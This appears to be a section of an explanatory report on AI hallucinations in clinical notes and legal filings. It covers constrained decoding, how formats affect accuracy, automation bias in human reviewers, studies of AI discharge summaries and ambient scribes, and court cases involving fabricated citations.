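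Some invented names still appeared because the grammar covered only code that referred to a library by name, and programs often use library features indirectly. There were fewer correct answers partly because the documentation was incomplete, so the grammar blocked features that exist. Constrained generation therefore rules out invented names only in the parts of a text that the rules cover, and only to the extent that the list of allowed names is accurate.

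### Does a fixed format make answers worse?

Researchers disagree about whether constraints also make models reason worse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models with four formats, including JSON, a common way to write labelled fields. For the six open models, just asking for a format lowered accuracy on reasoning tests by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Asking for a format barely lowered accuracy for three recent commercial models, but enforcing it left one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, 15.9 points below its free-text accuracy, mostly because of formats other than JSON.

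Nguyen and colleagues report that enforcing a format does no harm when the prompt and expected format stay the same, and that it can raise accuracy by up to 17.4%. Much of that gain came from constraints that contained information about the answer. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the constraint allowed only four-letter answers. Few fields in a medical chart allow a constraint with such helpful information.

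The two results conflict less than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues' proof treats the model's reasoning as fixed and applies the constraint only to the final answer, whereas the losses in *The Format Tax* arose mainly when models had to reason inside the format. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting a model answer freely and then copy its answer into the format.

The effect also depends on the model. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), the same JSON form did not change Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy but lowered a smaller Claude Haiku model's by 36 points. Even Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics. For very small models, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of the "wrong answer, valid schema", which software will accept without raising an error. These tests measured accuracy on problems such as mathematics and logic, not inventions in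 clinical notes, but a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers has reason to compare both set-ups.

### What the list has to contain

Applying constrained decoding to a new domain requires little more than a new list of valid outputs. The list must be complete and current. Diagnosis codes and package registries nearly meet both requirements. A hospital's drug list may not, because patients also take drugs that other doctors prescribed. In US law, limiting citations to the incomplete free database that Liu and colleagues used would make some genuine cases impossible to cite. Canada's single database for all courts would be a better basis.

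A complete list can still be too broad. Metformin is on any hospital's list, so the constraint would not stop a scribe from adding it to the note of a patient who never mentioned it. Limiting the field to drugs named in the transcript would stop that error. It would also block a correct entry of furosemide when the patient said only "my diuretic", and it would still allow the spouse's anxiety medication if the transcript named it.

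Open conversation rarely has a usable list of allowed outputs, because nobody can write down every true and helpful sentence in advance. Software can enforce a sentence's form, but that doesn't make the sentence correct. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states the same limit for computer programs. When DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays for Adam Kalai, all three were valid dates, so a date field would have accepted them. Designers can still constrain the parts of a conversational system whose allowed outputs can be specified in advance. AMIE, for example, restricts the agent that writes the treatment plan and its references, while a separate agent talks to the patient.

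## Do human reviewers catch what is left?

Most deployments rely on a person, such as the doctor who signs a draft note or the lawyer who signs a brief, to find the errors that software leaves in the text. Researchers can test these reviewers as they would test a detector, by counting the errors they miss.

Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists catch wrong AI suggestions, in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated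 suggestion despite evidence against it.

Classifying an image differs from checking a page of prose, and few real products are wrong so often. But language models can have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong.

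### Less editing, more errors

The most direct test on clinical text comes from NYU Langone Health in New York. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. For each of 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, they had the physician's summary and a draft generated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by a tool in Epic's record system. Ten residents (doctors in training) edited both versions without knowing which was which. They had 10 minutes to read the chart and three minutes to edit each version.

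The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Eight senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions, two doctors to each pair. They rated the AI versions as more complete but as having more "confabulations", which in this study means any invented or erroneous entry. The physician's version had fewer in 52 of the 200 comparisons, the AI version had fewer in 19, and 129 were tied. The difference was slight in 43 of the 52 comparisons that favored the physician. Nobody assessed whether the errors could have harmed a patient.

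Small and colleagues interpret the lighter editing as a sign of better drafts. It could also mean that residents overlooked errors, and both may be true. As in the UC Davis scribe data, the amount of editing is a poor guide to accuracy.

The paper also calls its result the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. That is possible, but nobody rated the summaries before editing, so the AI drafts may have started with more errors. The physicians' summaries also had an extra safeguard, because a doctor from the patient's own team wrote them before a resident reviewed them, whereas only the resident reviewed the AI drafts.

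Some of the errors came from a workaround that newer models don't need. The older models could not process a whole chart at once, so the tool summarised the notes, combined them into daily summaries and then summarised the differences between days. This often put events in the wrong order.

The time limit matters more for today's systems. VeriFact, the Stanford claim checker, split one hospital summary into 30 claims. A reviewer with three minutes to edit that summary would have six seconds per claim, but the clinicians who labelled VeriFact's test data took about two and a half minutes per judgement. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025), a commentary on the NYU study, suggests that the short chart review and the unfamiliar patients may have made subtle errors harder to detect. Doctors on real wards face both problems when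 they discharge a patient whom a colleague treated.

### The errors physicians noticed at Stanford

Stanford tested MedAgentBrief, the system that builds a summary note by note, on a 24-bed hospital unit from August to October 2025. The results appeared in JAMA Network Open in May 2026. The software, now running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a new draft for each patient every night. It produced 1,274 drafts, covering 384 discharges. The 11 physicians used the AI text in 57% of those discharges, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

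The physicians also gave feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. Inaccurate statements about a patient's stay are also hallucinations by this report's definition, so the physicians reported hallucinations in between 20 and 22 summaries. They judged that 88 of the unedited summaries had no potential for harm, 11 could cause mild harm, though in most of these it was unlikely, and one was likely to cause moderate harm.

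In the last case, described in Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, the draft recorded a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Two independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk.

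These safety results come from the same physicians whose job was to catch the errors, so the study can't show how many errors they missed. The feedback also underrepresents the summaries that physicians didn't use. It covered 88 of the 219 they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't, and a physician may well have ignored a draft because it was bad.

The physicians' impressions of the time they saved were also unreliable. They thought the tool saved them more than 10 minutes per summary, but the record system's logs, available for seven of them, showed that the median time fell by at most 2.9 minutes for five and rose for two. The researchers think this is because checking a draft feels like less work than writing one. Burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a four-point scale, but there was no comparison group and two of the ten physicians surveyed got worse.

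One physician found the drafts most helpful for patients with long, complicated stays whom the physician had met shortly before discharge. In these cases, the reviewer is also least able to recognise errors in the draft from memory.

### A link for every claim

Duke's Scout searches and summarises charts, linking every claim to the passage of the note it came from and displaying that passage. In a randomised trial, Gao and colleagues had 20 clinicians and other staff from seven specialties each complete ten tasks, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. Each participant used Scout for five tasks and only the ordinary record system for the other five, in random order. None of them knew the patients, and all were instructed to verify their work.

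The tasks took an average of 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without it, a saving of 37.6%. Senior physicians who knew the charts then scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher with Scout, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.61. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to half a point, and the interval excludes a loss that large. Completeness was 0.84 points higher with Scout.

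This is better evidence than Stanford's, because the people who judged quality had not done the work. It indicates that a person checking AI output can be faster without becoming less accurate. It doesn't show that the links were responsible, because nobody used Scout without them. The trial also didn't measure how many of Scout's errors the participants corrected.

The participants rated their own performance 4.8 points lower out of 100 when they used Scout, although the graders found no loss of quality. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of facts they have looked up themselves. Some doubt may help a reviewer if it leads to more checking.

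Independent evidence supports making claims easy to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify, and that explanations from the software do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A link to the original note, by contrast, lets the reader compare the claim with text that the model did not write. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, NYU has since added such links for every fact in its summaries and plans a randomised trial.

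But a link can lead to a real passage that is out of date. When Duke's researchers checked Scout's claims by hand, one kind of genuine error they found was a statement based on an old note that a later note contradicted. A reviewer who followed the link would see the old note supporting the statement, and would catch the error only if they knew the record or searched the later notes.

### Reviewers who were in the room

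The clinician who saw the patient usually reviews the AI scribe's draft. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a 16-week trial by 100 clinicians at outpatient clinics on Australia's Gold Coast, covering 7,499 consultations. Of the 43 clinicians who answered a survey, 47% reported hallucinations, and a fifth of those clinicians said the hallucinations were frequent. They included medications, drug allergies, blood pressures and smoking status that nobody had discussed.

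The 47% is the share of respondents (about 20 people) who had noticed at least one hallucination, not the share of notes that contained one. It would include a clinician who found one hallucination in 100 notes, but exclude a clinician who noticed none because they never read the drafts.

The 58% figure in the paper's abstract measures shared wording between drafts and final notes, averaged over 21 pairs. The abstract gives the impression that clinicians accepted 58% of the drafts unchanged, but the figure does not show how many drafts anyone signed without reading.

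Interviews in the same study show why being present isn't enough to catch errors. One doctor predicted that colleagues would stop checking once they got used to the scribe, because "busy doctors don't check things". Another found a long passage in a draft, could not remember whether the patient had said it, and resorted to "just trusting what it wrote down". The same doctor thought a full check might take as long as writing the note. In simulations cited by *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

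Clinicians also vary widely in how much they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. 41% corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% corrected a tenth or less. Those who correct little may have better drafts, or they may read them less carefully. Many also found more errors when several people were in the room, which probably also makes it harder for the doctor to remember who said what.

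Careful review can remove most errors of some kinds. *For the record* cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words may be easier to catch than fabrications, because they often make no sense, as when nebivolol became "no fun", whereas an invented blood pressure looks normal. Omissions are harder still, since the reviewer has to remember something that isn't on the page.

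### Citations that nobody looked up

Many people who file court papers don't look up the cases they cite, even though invented cases should be easier to catch than invented blood pressures, because a lawyer can look up a case without having witnessed the events. The best-known record of these failures is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. It covers court and tribunal decisions, mostly ones that found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material.

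One early case is Mata v. Avianca, from June 2023, in which two New York lawyers cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. A check has to use a source independent of the model, which even legal databases briefly were not. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the judge attached one of the fake opinions to the ruling as an example, and Westlaw and Lexis added its text to their databases, with links in its citations that led to other fake cases. They removed the text within days.

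By October 2026 the database listed 2,203 matters, of which 1,264 were from 2026, according to Demir. At least three trends could contribute to that growth:

- More people use AI to write court papers, and newer models put more citations in each one, as Liu and colleagues found.
- Courts and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases, and Charlotin has found more of the resulting decisions.
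- A larger share of the people who use AI may be failing to check its output.

The totals are some evidence that recording has improved. In late December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide count at 712. The October figures imply 939 decisions from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added roughly 200 older ones later. The third trend can't be measured from the database, because nobody knows how many people used AI and checked the result. If use doubled and courts caught twice as large a share of the false citations, the count would quadruple even if people checked as carefully as before.

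In each confirmed case, review before filing still failed. About 60% of the US cases that UNC Law Library counted in June 2026 involved people representing themselves. The rest involved lawyers, some of whom told courts they had lacked the time to check. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a local lawyer received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

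Looking up case names would not catch every fabrication. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports on a filing in which ChatGPT invented police testimony. Someone would have had to read the trial record to find that error, which is closer to checking a summary against a patient's chart.

Courts are responding with rules. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Such a rule makes the duty clear, but it doesn't give self-represented litigants access to a legal database or hurried lawyers more time to check citations.

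Law also has a second round of review that medicine lacks, because the opposing side gains by exposing a false citation and the judge may check it too. The next doctor to read a discharge summary has no such reason to doubt it. The smaller number of publicly reported fabrications in medicine is therefore weak evidence that medical reviewers catch more of them.

### Testing the reviewer

Hospitals could find out what their reviewers miss by copying the mammogram experiment. They could plant known errors in practice drafts, have doctors review them under normal time pressure, and count how many errors remain. The NYU, Stanford and Duke studies did not do this. Such a test could also measure whether reviewers catch more errors when drafts include source links, or when they treated the patient themselves.

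It could also show whether automated flags help. Flags direct a reviewer's limited time to doubtful claims, but about two-thirds of the flags that Duke's researchers checked by hand were false alarms. A doctor who checks the chart for about two false alarms for every real error may start dismissing flags without reading them. A detector that finds slightly fewer errors but raises far fewer false alarms could therefore leave fewer errors in the signed note.

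### A patient alone with a chatbot

Someone who asks a chatbot about their own symptoms has no professional reviewer, and their beliefs can make the answer worse. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam cases turned into conversations with simulated patients. Ordinary conversation changed diagnostic accuracy by at most six percentage points, but accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patient had a biased view of the illness.

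Unlike most reviewers, patients know their own history first-hand, so they can immediately see when a chatbot has the wrong medication or date. But most are much less able to judge the advice itself, and a link to a medical paper helps only readers who can tell whether the paper supports the advice.
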